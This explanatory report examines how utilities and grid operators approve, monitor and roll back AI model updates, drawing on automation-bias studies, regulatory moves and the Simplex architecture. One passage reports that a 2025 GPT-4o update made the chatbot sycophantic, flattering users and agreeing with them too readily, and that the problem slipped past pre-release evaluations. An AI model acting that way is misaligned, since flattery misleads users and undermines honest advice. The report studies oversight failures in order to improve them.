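New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered the inventory of AI uses mentioned earlier. There are no findings yet, although Utility Dive's headline called the inventory an audit. The first reports are due by about 16 November. Utilities will then have to report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the commission will use the information to decide what rules it needs. National Grid, one of the companies affected, told WXXI it would supply the inventory.

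The commission plans to judge each utility's AI procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", Utility Dive reports. If those frameworks resemble the guidance from the security agencies, a utility could do well in this review without naming anyone who approves a retrained model. The commission could avoid this by asking each utility for the name or job title of the person who approved its last three updates.

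Connecticut may follow. In October, Attorney General William Tong and the state's consumer counsel petitioned its utility regulator to review each AI system, the outside vendors involved and the level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Tong said his office knows that utilities use AI, but that the extent of their use is not public.

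State regulators are unlikely to start approving updates to most of these models soon, because a commission can't approve updates to models it doesn't know exist. For now, operators and their vendors decide, under the terms of their contracts.

### Matching the approver to the consequences

An operator with many models needs more than one approval route. The banking regulators rate a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much depends on its output. A utility could do something similar, as in the hypothetical tiers below.

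| If the model is badly wrong | Example | Who tests an update | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility loses a little money | Forecast for an office building's energy use | Software, under a plan agreed in advance | The engineer named as the model's owner approves the plan once a year |
| The utility loses a lot of money or has to use its reserves | Day-ahead load forecaster | An engineer who didn't build it | The operations manager |
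| People could lose an essential service or get hurt | Model that decides when to disconnect customers | An independent team | A senior committee, plus the regulator where the law requires it |

Suppose a utility has 30 models in the lowest tier, eight in the middle and two at the top. If it retrains the lower two tiers monthly and the top tier twice a year, software handles 360 updates a year, the operations manager decides on 96, or about two a week, and the committee reviews four, so it can give each one a full day.

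Models in the same class of software can belong in different tiers. A model that covers only pumps with a spare might belong in the middle tier, while one that covers the only pump supplying a hospital belongs in the top tier. The team that wants a quick approval shouldn't choose the tier.

Tiers can also hide risks that build up across models. The Federal Reserve and its partners tell banks to consider risk in aggregate, including when several models rely on the same data or assumptions. If all 30 low-tier models use one vendor's weather feed, an update to that feed could disrupt them all at once. The feed therefore needs a higher tier than any model that depends on it. The regulators also advise banks to keep watching minor models in case they become important. An office-building forecast would move up a tier if the utility began using it to cut power to its customers' buildings.

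### An emergency route

Sometimes the model in service fails before anyone can finish testing its replacement. Under the banking guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The regulators don't set a deadline for finishing the validation, so a temporary model could become permanent because it hasn't yet caused trouble.

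A utility should let only one named person on each shift use the route, and that person should write down the reason before the release so that the record can't be changed later to look better. The control room should get a brief note on what has changed. The approval should expire on a fixed date, perhaps 14 days later, unless a reviewer who took no part in the decision renews it. The person who grants it must also decide in advance what will run if it lapses.

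The utility should count how often it uses the emergency route. If one update in 50 is approved this way, the rules are working, but if it's one in five, either the normal process is too slow or people have learned that calling an update urgent gets it approved. It is just as important to review the cases in which the emergency model did well, because a lucky result can encourage another risky decision.

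### Two days before a heatwave

On a Tuesday afternoon, a vendor offers a grid operator a new version of its load-forecasting model. Weather forecasters expect five days of extreme heat starting Thursday. The vendor reports that the new version cut hot-day error by one percentage point for its other customers. The operator's current version has a hot-day error of 3.6 percent.

The operator's engineers have stored data from six hot days last summer. They replay those days overnight, after adding an estimate for the data centre that opened in March. The new version is 0.4 points better on average, but with so few days, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 points better to 0.1 points worse. Only the vendor knows whether it used those six days to train the new version. If it did, the result overstates the improvement.

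| Party | What they know | What they don't know | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | What changed, and how other customers fared | How this grid has changed since last summer | A customer, and any damages the contract allows |
| Operator's engineers | The old version's errors and the overnight results | What the vendor trained on | Their reputation |
| Control-room operators | The corrections they make by habit, and the state of the reserves | Why the two versions differ | Control of the grid on the worst day of the year |
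| Operations manager | What a shortage would cost, and what extra capacity is for sale | The details of either version | The operator's money, and possibly the job |
| Customers | Almost nothing | Almost everything | Their electricity, in dangerous heat |

Control room operators' knowledge is easy to overlook. If they still add 200 megawatts on humid evenings, as in the earlier example, after an update makes that correction unnecessary, they will plan for too much. That is safer than planning for too little, but if they had been used to subtracting 200 megawatts, a better model would have left the grid short.

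The operator can roughly compare the costs. Suppose each point of error costs $50,000 a day during the heatwave, ten times the usual figure. Reducing the error by 0.4 points for five days would save $100,000. Suppose also that software installed after one night's testing has a one in 20 chance of a serious fault, such as a wrong time zone or a missing input, and that such a fault would cost $3 million. The expected loss is $150,000, which is more than the saving, so the operator should wait. Installing the update would be better if the chance of a fault were below about one in 30, but nobody can estimate that chance so precisely by Wednesday.

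The operations manager should decide whether to approve an update and sign the decision, because the manager can weigh a shortage against the price of spare capacity and is accountable for the result. The engineers should sign the test results, and the shift supervisor should be able to block a release that the control room isn't ready for. A committee that meets monthly can't decide in time, and neither the vendor nor a state commission knows enough about the grid's current conditions.

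After a refusal, the engineers can still run the new version in shadow mode and show both forecasts to the control room. If the old version predicts 12,000 megawatts and the new one 12,300, the manager can buy enough capacity for the higher figure. That costs money but avoids relying on either version alone. The shadow run also adds five hot days to the evidence, for a total of 11. The engineers could then measure the difference between the versions to within about 0.3 points instead of 0.5.

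The emergency route would be right if the old version were clearly failing. Suppose the old version did so badly on the hottest of the stored days that the engineers expect the new one to be 3 points better. Releasing the new version would then save $750,000 over five days, five times the expected loss from a fault. The manager should release it, tell the control room to stop applying the 200-megawatt correction, and let the approval expire when the hot weather ends.

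All of this assumes that the operator can choose whether to accept an update. If the forecaster runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor could replace it at midnight on Wednesday, and the manager might find out only when the forecasts change. The operator can prevent this when negotiating the contract by including a clause that bars version changes during a declared emergency unless the operations manager agrees in writing.

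## How reliably people detect a degraded model

The fourth premise in the case for human approval is that the operations manager can tell a bad model from a good one. A contract that lets the manager refuse an update is useful only if the manager knows when to refuse.

Most experiments test whether people notice single wrong outputs, as a control-room operator might notice a load forecast of 20,000 megawatts on a grid that has never needed more than 12,000. An engineer may instead need to notice a slow decline across hundreds of forecasts that each looked reasonable, and an approver may need to refuse a bad candidate model based on its test report before it goes live. Someone who is good at noticing single wrong outputs may still fail at either of these tasks.

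### Hit rates and false alarms

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of bad updates they refuse, and their false-alarm rate is the share of good updates they refuse. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who refuses every update has a hit rate of 100 percent.

Suppose 5 percent of updates are bad, and reviewers refuse 80 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the results are:

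| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad updates | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good updates | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All updates | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The review cuts the share of all updates that are bad and go live from 5 percent to 1 percent. But only 40 of the 135 refusals, about 30 percent, are correct, so an engineer who complains about a refusal will usually be right. The review is still worthwhile if releasing a bad update does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as refusing a good one (95 wrong refusals divided by 40 correct ones).

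These reviewers make the right decision in 895 of 1,000 cases, while someone who approved everything without reading the reports would be right in 950. An operator that judged reviewers by their share of correct decisions would therefore rate them below someone who approved everything unread.

Better automatic tests can reduce the share of a reviewer's refusals that are correct. If 50 of 1,000 updates are bad, and the tests remove 40 of those and no good ones, the reviewer sees 10 bad updates and 950 good ones. A reviewer who refuses 80 percent of bad updates and 10 percent of good ones would then refuse 8 bad updates and 95 good ones, so only about 8 percent of refusals would be correct, compared with about 30 percent without the tests. After a few months, the reviewer might reasonably assume that any update that has passed the tests is fine.

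A reviewer can also raise the hit rate just by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at reading the evidence. The load forecaster's daily error averages 2.0 percent when the model is healthy and 3.0 percent when it has degraded, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in both cases. A reviewer who judges the model by one day's error, and calls it degraded at 3.0 percent or more, has a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Lowering the limit to 2.5 percent raises those rates to 84 and 16 percent.

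Operators will find it hard to measure these rates from their own records. An operations manager who decides on 96 updates a year, as in the earlier example, would see about five bad ones. Engineers can find out whether a rejected update was bad only if they keep running it in shadow mode, and for the pump model even that may not be enough.

### Watching automation in simulators

Recent simulator studies provide more evidence on whether AI helps control-room operators than on whether operators notice when it fails. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant.

 

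*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports that an AI adviser in a simulated control room can improve performance and reduce mental workload. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 to measure how much different kinds of support helped, and the best-supported group had the AI adviser. The paper also warns that operators may come to depend on the adviser and lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant is doing. The benefits were measured while the adviser worked properly, so they don't show how people would cope as it degrades.

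A railway study comes closer because it varied the AI's mistakes. In one experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 participants saw versions of an AI that made no mistakes, missed people, or both missed people and gave false alarms. The participants came from a Dresden university's pool of volunteers, so we can infer little from the experiment about trained railway staff.

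In the classic experiment on monitoring reliable automation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. After about 20 minutes, they caught substantially fewer of these if the software's reliability was constant than if it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. When watching for faults was their only task, they did it very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

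*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a version with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the software caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low one. After 40 minutes, participants whose software alternated between the settings were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low when the setting was constant, with no significant difference between high and low.

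For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. Participants who were used to software that behaved consistently improved, but they did not catch up with the others. The 1992 report suggests that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if its behaviour doesn't change. Users of a load forecaster that has performed steadily for three years have good reason to form such an opinion.

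Later research extended the idea from monitoring to taking back control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that found what researchers call the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed.

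Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the predicted trade-offs of greater automation apply to experts doing complex work. For their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and they found no sign of the predicted changes in workload or in performance after a failure. In a reply to another researcher, they said they prefer to build knowledge from realistic simulations rather than rely mainly on "models of questionable predictive value".

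Their result is a good reason not to apply a percentage from a student experiment to a control room. It is weaker evidence that trained crews are immune, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that controlled experiments are difficult because real operators can reach a successful outcome in many different ways. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also used expert participants in a complex simulation with three levels of automation, and report that their findings support some of the laboratory results.

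The failures in all these experiments also differ from those of a degrading model. In the 1992 experiment, a fault lasted ten seconds and another followed within a minute or so, whereas an operator who approves 96 updates a year may go months between bad ones.

### Noticing one wrong output

The most detailed field evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Starting in August 2016, call workers saw a risk score of 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the cases that the software flagged as highest-risk. The county later found that database queries had sometimes returned zeros by mistake, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

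*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the correct scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

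Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the software had flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all flagged cases.

These percentages only approximate hit and false-alarm rates, because a worker could have a good reason to override a correct score, such as something the caller said. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed the same episode with regression models and again found that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. The workers showed a slight tendency towards automation bias where closing a case required a supervisor's approval.

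The workers heard the call, could look up the original records when the model had received zeros, and had done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all three advantages probably helped, though they couldn't test this. A new employee at a water utility who sees only a list of flagged pumps would have none of them.

Hospital clinicians did much worse in a randomised experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each was asked to read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model and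 others with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the predictions. Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0 percent.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

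Showing clinicians the explanations reduced the harm by about 2 points, which could easily have been chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly showed the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

A biased model lowered these clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a sound one raised it. If the model were biased in one case out of five and sound in the rest, the clinicians would be about as accurate with it as without it.

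The hotline workers were making real decisions about children, and most of the errors in their scores were mild, while the clinicians were answering a survey and faced deliberate, systematic bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that people show less automation bias when they have a real stake in the task. Of the studies it reviewed, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Experts doing something close to their own job showed much weaker bias or none. Diagnosis was the clinicians' job, so they are an exception to this pattern.

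Estimates also depend on what counts as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, asked participants to make an identification, then showed some of them an AI's identification. It counted switching to a wrong answer to match the AI as automation bias, and the rate was below 10 percent in both groups. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which the first answer was right.

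Such measures leave out errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A degraded pump model would cause this error each time it failed to flag a worn pump, and the crew would have no wrong advice to reject.

People also pay more attention to some outputs than to others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If water-utility staff behave the same way, they might question a pump's risk score when it jumps to 95 percent but not notice when the model starts rating dozens of worn pumps at 20 percent instead of 40.

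### Noticing a slow decline

Nobody appears to have published a study of how long control-room operators take to notice that a live model's errors are growing month by month, or how often they never notice. The evidence is therefore indirect.

People without aids would probably find it difficult to notice a model degrading slowly. If a load-forecasting model's average error grows by 0.1 percentage points a month, it takes ten months to go from 2.0 to 3.0 percent. Chance alone changes the error by about 0.13 points from one month to the next, so staff who compare each month with the one before will rarely see anything unusual. The change is obvious if they compare the tenth month with the original 2.0 percent. A chart with a fixed baseline would probably help more than telling people to be vigilant.

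The 1992 flight-simulation report includes a small experiment on subtle faults. Software took over one of the participants' tasks and occasionally did it slightly badly. It let a steering target drift slowly, reacted late to an abnormal gauge, or switched off a fuel pump late. The participants later reported noticing 50 percent of the steering faults, 40 percent of the gauge faults and 25 percent of the pump faults. The researchers didn't ask after every block, so that people wouldn't go looking for faults, which makes the test more like ordinary work. But only six people supervised each task, and each fault played out within minutes.

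The hotline workers corrected many individual scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the workers might have detected the glitch itself if the tool had shown them its inputs. Overriding an odd score deals with one family's case, but to discover that the software is broken, someone has to collect many odd scores from different workers and look for a pattern. An operator could make this possible by logging every override with a short reason and having an engineer read the log each week.

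Without such a log, skilled staff can hide a model's decline by correcting its forecasts. Suppose the load-forecasting model underestimates the evening peak by another 20 megawatts each month, and an experienced operator raises the forecast to compensate. After ten months, the model is 200 megawatts too low, but the corrected forecast is as accurate as before. A drift alarm that tracks the corrected forecast will not go off, and the decline may become visible only when that operator is away.

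Records of corrections on real grids would help to show how often this happens. Grid companies publish forecast errors, but they do not appear to publish comparisons of the model's original forecasts with the versions their staff corrected. An operator could easily record the original forecast, the correction, who made it and the actual load. If the model predicts 10,000 megawatts, a forecaster raises this to 10,200, and the load turns out to be 10,150, the correction reduced the error from 150 megawatts to 50. After a few hundred corrections, the operator would know whether its staff improve the forecast and whether they have begun to correct it more often.

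In an experiment outside infrastructure, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) gave chatbot users a display based on the model's internal activity, so that they could see its behaviour drift during a conversation. As the title indicates, users' judgements improved. But one participant ignored the display, which showed a negative empathy score at every turn and flagged a sharp fall at the sixth, and gave the model the highest possible rating for empathy. This may have been reasonable, since the replies read as supportive and the internal score is itself an estimate. An engineer faces a similar choice when a model's forecasts look good but an input monitor gives a warning.

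### Refusing a bad candidate

An approver has one advantage over a control-room operator because the approver is asked for a decision and doesn't have to stay attentive for months. But the approver mostly sees test results, and can't reject a model for a fault the tests didn't cover unless other evidence suggests it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it.

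Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest mistake was to favor automated evaluations and user trials over the testers' judgment. The testers were right in hindsight, but one case can't show how much weight such unease deserves, because that depends on how often testers also feel uneasy about good updates.

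If 5 percent of updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the bad ones and 30 percent of the good ones, an update that makes a tester uneasy has about a 12 percent chance of being bad. If testers feel uneasy about only 5 percent of good updates, the chance is about 46 percent. A company can find out which case is closer to its own by recording testers' doubts before each release and later checking whether they were right. Until then, the sensible response to vague unease is to delay the release for a few days and ask the testers for examples that engineers can turn into a test.

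A utility could make a mistake similar to the one made with GPT-4o, although a chatbot's tone is much harder to score than a load forecast. Suppose the utility's test report covers only average error, and an experienced control-room operator says that the new model "doesn't feel right" on windy evenings. The approver then has to decide whether one person's impression outweighs a good score.

Air traffic control may offer a more formal approach. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to AI agents. This kind of examination lets assessors watch the agents work as well as see their average scores. To measure how often assessors detect a faulty agent, researchers would have to include some agents with known faults and not tell the assessors which they were.

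### Aids that might help

Making it easier to disagree with the machine looks more promising than providing explanations, a popular remedy that the clinicians' results do little to support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. This fits the hotline finding that workers leaned slightly towards the tool when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Approving and refusing an update should therefore take the same amount of work. If a manager can approve an update with one click but has to write two pages to refuse it, the extra work will lower the hit rate.

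In that experiment, people who liked AI were also less likely to correct it, which is a reason to choose approvers who didn't champion the model.

A reviewer could make an independent judgement before seeing the model's answer. Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of this approach as mixed, but it does show whether the model changed the reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better. For the load forecaster, control room staff could write down their own estimate of the next day's peak once a week before opening the model's. Nobody seems to have tested a version for approvers, who could write down in advance which results would justify refusal, so that good average performance isn't later used to excuse a bad result during a freeze.

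Fewer false drift alarms should make engineers more willing to check each one. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues) and *Managing the unexpected* both studied support tools, including changes to alarms, for people in simulated control rooms. But those alarms concern the plant, where a pressure reading may require action within minutes. A drift alarm starts an investigation that may last days, so changes that improve the response to plant alarms may not do the same for drift alarms.

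**Rotation and undivided attention.** In the 1993 experiment, detection suffered after about 20 minutes of constant automation, but people who had nothing else to do detected faults very efficiently. Giving approvers an uninterrupted hour may therefore help more than changing shifts frequently. Rotation could also backfire when a model degrades slowly, because a new engineer, though not yet used to the model's growing errors, doesn't know what was normal a year ago.

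**Practice and training.** *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency in novices or experts. It also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A second approver therefore adds less protection than it appears to. Practice at doing the job without the model may be more useful. The hotline workers had that experience, but their case doesn't prove that it made the difference.

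**Seeded faults.** An operator can occasionally give reviewers a candidate it knows is bad and see whether they refuse it. If they approve it, airtight controls must keep it out of live use. The best evidence for this method is indirect. In the 1992 experiment, people caught more faults when the software's reliability varied, but a steady supply of extra faults made no significant difference. This suggests that seeded faults should come at irregular intervals, for example several in one month and none in the next.

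Seeding also raises the share of refusals that are correct. If the operations manager sees 96 real updates a year, of which 5 percent are bad, and the engineers add 12 seeded bad ones, about 60 percent of refusals will be correct instead of 30 percent. The manager gets more practice at finding real faults, and the engineers can measure the manager's hit rate, though only roughly at first. A manager who catches 16 out of 20 seeded updates has a hit rate of 80 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 56 to 94 percent, and testing 20 updates at one a month takes 20 months.

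The same method could begin to fill the gap in research on slow decline. A utility could replay a year of old forecasts to its control-room staff in a training simulator, add 0.1 percentage points of error each month, and record when anyone reports a problem. If only half of the staff saw a chart with a fixed baseline, the utility would also learn how much the chart helps. The simulation would compress a year into a few days, giving staff less time to get used to the errors, so they would probably take longer to report a problem in real operation.

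## Rollback and fallback to a non-AI system

The fifth premise in the case for human approval is that refusing an update, or withdrawing one after release, leaves the system safe. A manager who does either still has to keep the grid running, with an older model or without a model.

Rollback to an earlier model is usually easier to arrange than fallback, but it works only if that model still performs well. Fallback doesn't depend on a trained model, but the equipment and people must be ready to take over. The operator might use a forecast that repeats the load from the same day last week, or have a person set the valves. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems and include ways of bypassing or replacing an AI system in their existing safety and incident procedures.

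### When the earlier model is worse

Rollback can fix a fault introduced by an update. For example, if a new load forecaster uses the wrong time zone, last month's version probably uses the right one. But if the model is performing badly because conditions have changed, the earlier version may be worse than the current one, because its training data are even older.

Suppose that in April an operator released a load forecaster that had learned from a few weeks of data on the new data centre. In July the data centre doubles its consumption, and the forecaster's error rises. The operator might have the following options.

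| Option in July | Daily error |
|---|---|
| Keep the April version | 3.4% |
| Roll back to the January version, trained before the data centre opened | 4.8% |
| Fall back on the load at the same hour last week | 3.9% |

The simple method beats the January version because last week's load already includes the data centre's extra demand. The simple method would do badly in a week when the weather changed, however. The best choice here is to keep the April version and add a correction until engineers can retrain it.

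In *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025) simulated a comparable change in a mobile network. Phones regularly describe their radio channel to the base station, and a model can compress that description. The researchers trained one model for small urban cells and another for large ones. When the simulated environment changed from small to large cells, switching to the large-cell model improved accuracy by about 10 percent compared with keeping the small-cell model. The simulation didn't include a rollback, but returning to the small-cell model would have given up that gain.

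The small-cell model's score could even rise after the change, because the radio channel in large cells is less complex. An alarm triggered only by falling accuracy would not have gone off, even though a better model was available.

The load forecaster's operator can run the January version and the simple method in shadow mode and score both every day, rather than guess how well they would perform. Scores for the pump model take months, so the engineer has to find out what has changed in the pumps and sensors since the earlier version was in use.

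### Carrying out a rollback

An old model file may not restore the old behaviour. For example, if a pump model predates the flow meter's recalibration, software has to scale the new readings down before the model can use them.

Warning thresholds cause similar trouble. If the utility lowered its threshold for an overhaul from 25 to 15 percent because a new version gave lower risk scores, the earlier version would flag far too many pumps at 15 percent. Interfaces can also be incompatible, as when an earlier forecaster produces 24 hourly values but the scheduling software now requires 96 quarter-hourly ones. The operator therefore has to store the model, data processing, thresholds and interface settings as one release, and test that the whole release still runs.

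3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, describes a register of AI models in its specification TS 28.105, which the European standards body ETSI published in October 2025. The register records each model's version, date, target function and deployment environment. When conditions suddenly change, an operator can use it to recall "the most applicable version", which may not be the previous one. The specification also covers groups of models that work together, and an operator would probably have to roll back such a group as a unit.

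With the release stored, a rollback could go as follows.

1. The operator sets the trigger in advance, for example a forecast that differs from the simple method by more than 10 percent for three hours in a row.
2. It names who may act at any hour. If only the operations manager can authorise a rollback, a fault at 3 a.m. may have to wait until someone wakes her.
3. That person or an automatic switch puts the stored release into service, and the control room gets a note about any habitual corrections that apply again.
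4. Control-room operators check the physical state of the plant, such as reservoir levels and which generators are running, before they rely on the restored model.
5. Engineers save the faulty version and its inputs and outputs, then look for the cause. They also block further automatic updates, since the same retraining process could otherwise produce the same fault the next day.

### What a rollback leaves behind

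The fourth step is necessary because restoring software does not undo what people and machines have already done with its output. Suppose a faulty model underestimates demand, so a grid operator doesn't start a power plant that needs eight hours to warm up. An engineer restores the earlier version at 2 p.m., four hours before the evening peak. The forecast is now right, but the plant can't be ready in time.

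A water utility's faulty model might draw a reservoir down by 3,000 cubic metres overnight. If the pumps supply 200 cubic metres an hour more than customers use, refilling it takes 15 hours. A faulty model of pump wear can leave worn pumps in service for months, and restoring the earlier version doesn't repair the pumps.

Withdrawing an update doesn't always restore the software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file contained instructions for detecting suspicious activity, not a retrained model, and a defect in it made the computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction,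 so technicians had to delete the file by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among the organisations that lost service.

If a utility has 600 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes to repair, ten technicians need 15 hours, plus travel to remote sites. A degraded forecaster would rarely crash the computer it runs on, so the episode can't be used to estimate how often model rollbacks fail. But it does show why recovery should not depend on a machine that the update may disable. A utility can keep the switch and the stored release on separate equipment, and send each update to a few machines first.

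### Whether there is enough time

A rollback or fallback prevents harm only if it finishes soon enough:

detection + decision + switching + stabilisation < time to harm

Stabilisation is the time the process takes to settle after the switch. The sum of all four times has to fit within the limit, so a fast switch doesn't help much if the decision takes an hour.

For example, a day-ahead load forecast might come out at 8 a.m., and the operator might use it at 2 p.m. to choose which power plants to run. If a bad update makes the forecast far too low, a comparison with the simple method reveals the error within ten minutes. An engineer and the operations manager then take an hour to decide to roll back, the old version takes 20 minutes to run, and planners take an hour to redo the schedule.

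In another example, a model controls a pump on a water main. The pressure is 6 bar, the pipe is safe up to 10 bar, and a faulty version of the model raises the pressure by 0.5 bar per second, so the pressure reaches the limit in eight seconds. The figures in both examples are hypothetical.

| | Forecast, person decides | Water main, person decides | Water main, automatic switch |
|---|---|---|---|
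| Detection | 10 minutes | 1 second | 1 second |
| Decision | 60 minutes | 20 seconds | Almost none |
| Switching and stabilisation | 80 minutes | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total | 2.5 hours | 23 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time to harm | 6 hours | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |

A person has hours to correct the forecast, but not enough time to correct the pressure. Even someone who reacted in five seconds would finish just as the pressure reached the limit. The controller therefore needs an automatic switch, and people have to choose the switch's limits and test it beforehand.

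The forecast passes only because the fault is obvious. If the error grows slowly, detection alone takes days, as with the drift alarms described earlier, and the operator bears the consequences of the bad forecasts in the meantime. How soon a fault causes trouble also depends on how the forecast is used. In August 2025, faulty wind and solar forecasts that set the output targets of Australian plants caused trouble within half an hour.

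Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, measured how quickly a rollback loses value when it is delayed. The experiment tested 150 new controllers of widely varying quality in a simplified simulation of a mobile network, where conditions changed as each new controller took over. One strategy always kept the new controller. Another returned to the trusted old one when performance fell below a threshold. A third blended the two controllers' outputs and reduced the new one's share when the system showed signs of instability. The table gives the average total shortfall in service over the period after the change.

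| Strategy | No added delay | Delay of 5 control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new controller | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Roll back below a threshold | 20.5 | 46.3 |
| Blend old and new | 7.6 | 35.0 |

A delay of five steps removed about 97 percent of the benefit of threshold rollback. Blending was less sensitive to delay, but at 40 steps its shortfall was 44.4, only 5.6 percent below that of keeping the new controller. The simulation assigns no physical duration to a step, so these results can't be converted into a limit in milliseconds. Prompt rollback more than halved the shortfall, so a change in conditions doesn't always make the old controller the worse choice.

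### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for switching automatically between controllers. It has an advanced controller, which performs well but nobody can prove safe, and a simple controller that engineers have verified is safe. A monitor selects which one controls the system. Engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers and updating control software on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), so it suits retrained models well.

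The simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so it can do less than the advanced one. On the water main, the model might save electricity by adjusting the pump to expected demand, while the simple controller only slows the pump when the pressure gets too high.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the states that the monitor has to tell apart, and its method can be applied to the water main.

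1. Engineers define the admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit. Here, the pressure must stay below 10 bar.
2. They calculate the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system within the limits from then on. The pump takes two seconds to slow down, during which the pressure can rise by another 1 bar, so the pressure must be below 9 bar when the simple controller takes over.
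3. They subtract a margin for what can happen between checks. If the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar a second and the monitor checks once a second, the margin is 0.5 bar.
4. The monitor switches to the simple controller at the first reading of 8.5 bar or more.
5. Control returns to the model only when the system is safe and stable, a condition that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes in its design. The utility might require a pressure below 7 bar for ten minutes, so that control doesn't pass back and forth.

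In the worst case, one reading is just under 8.5 bar and the next, a second later, is just under 9. The monitor then switches, and the pressure peaks just under 10. With ten checks a second, the margin would shrink to 0.05 bar and the model could keep running up to 8.95 bar.

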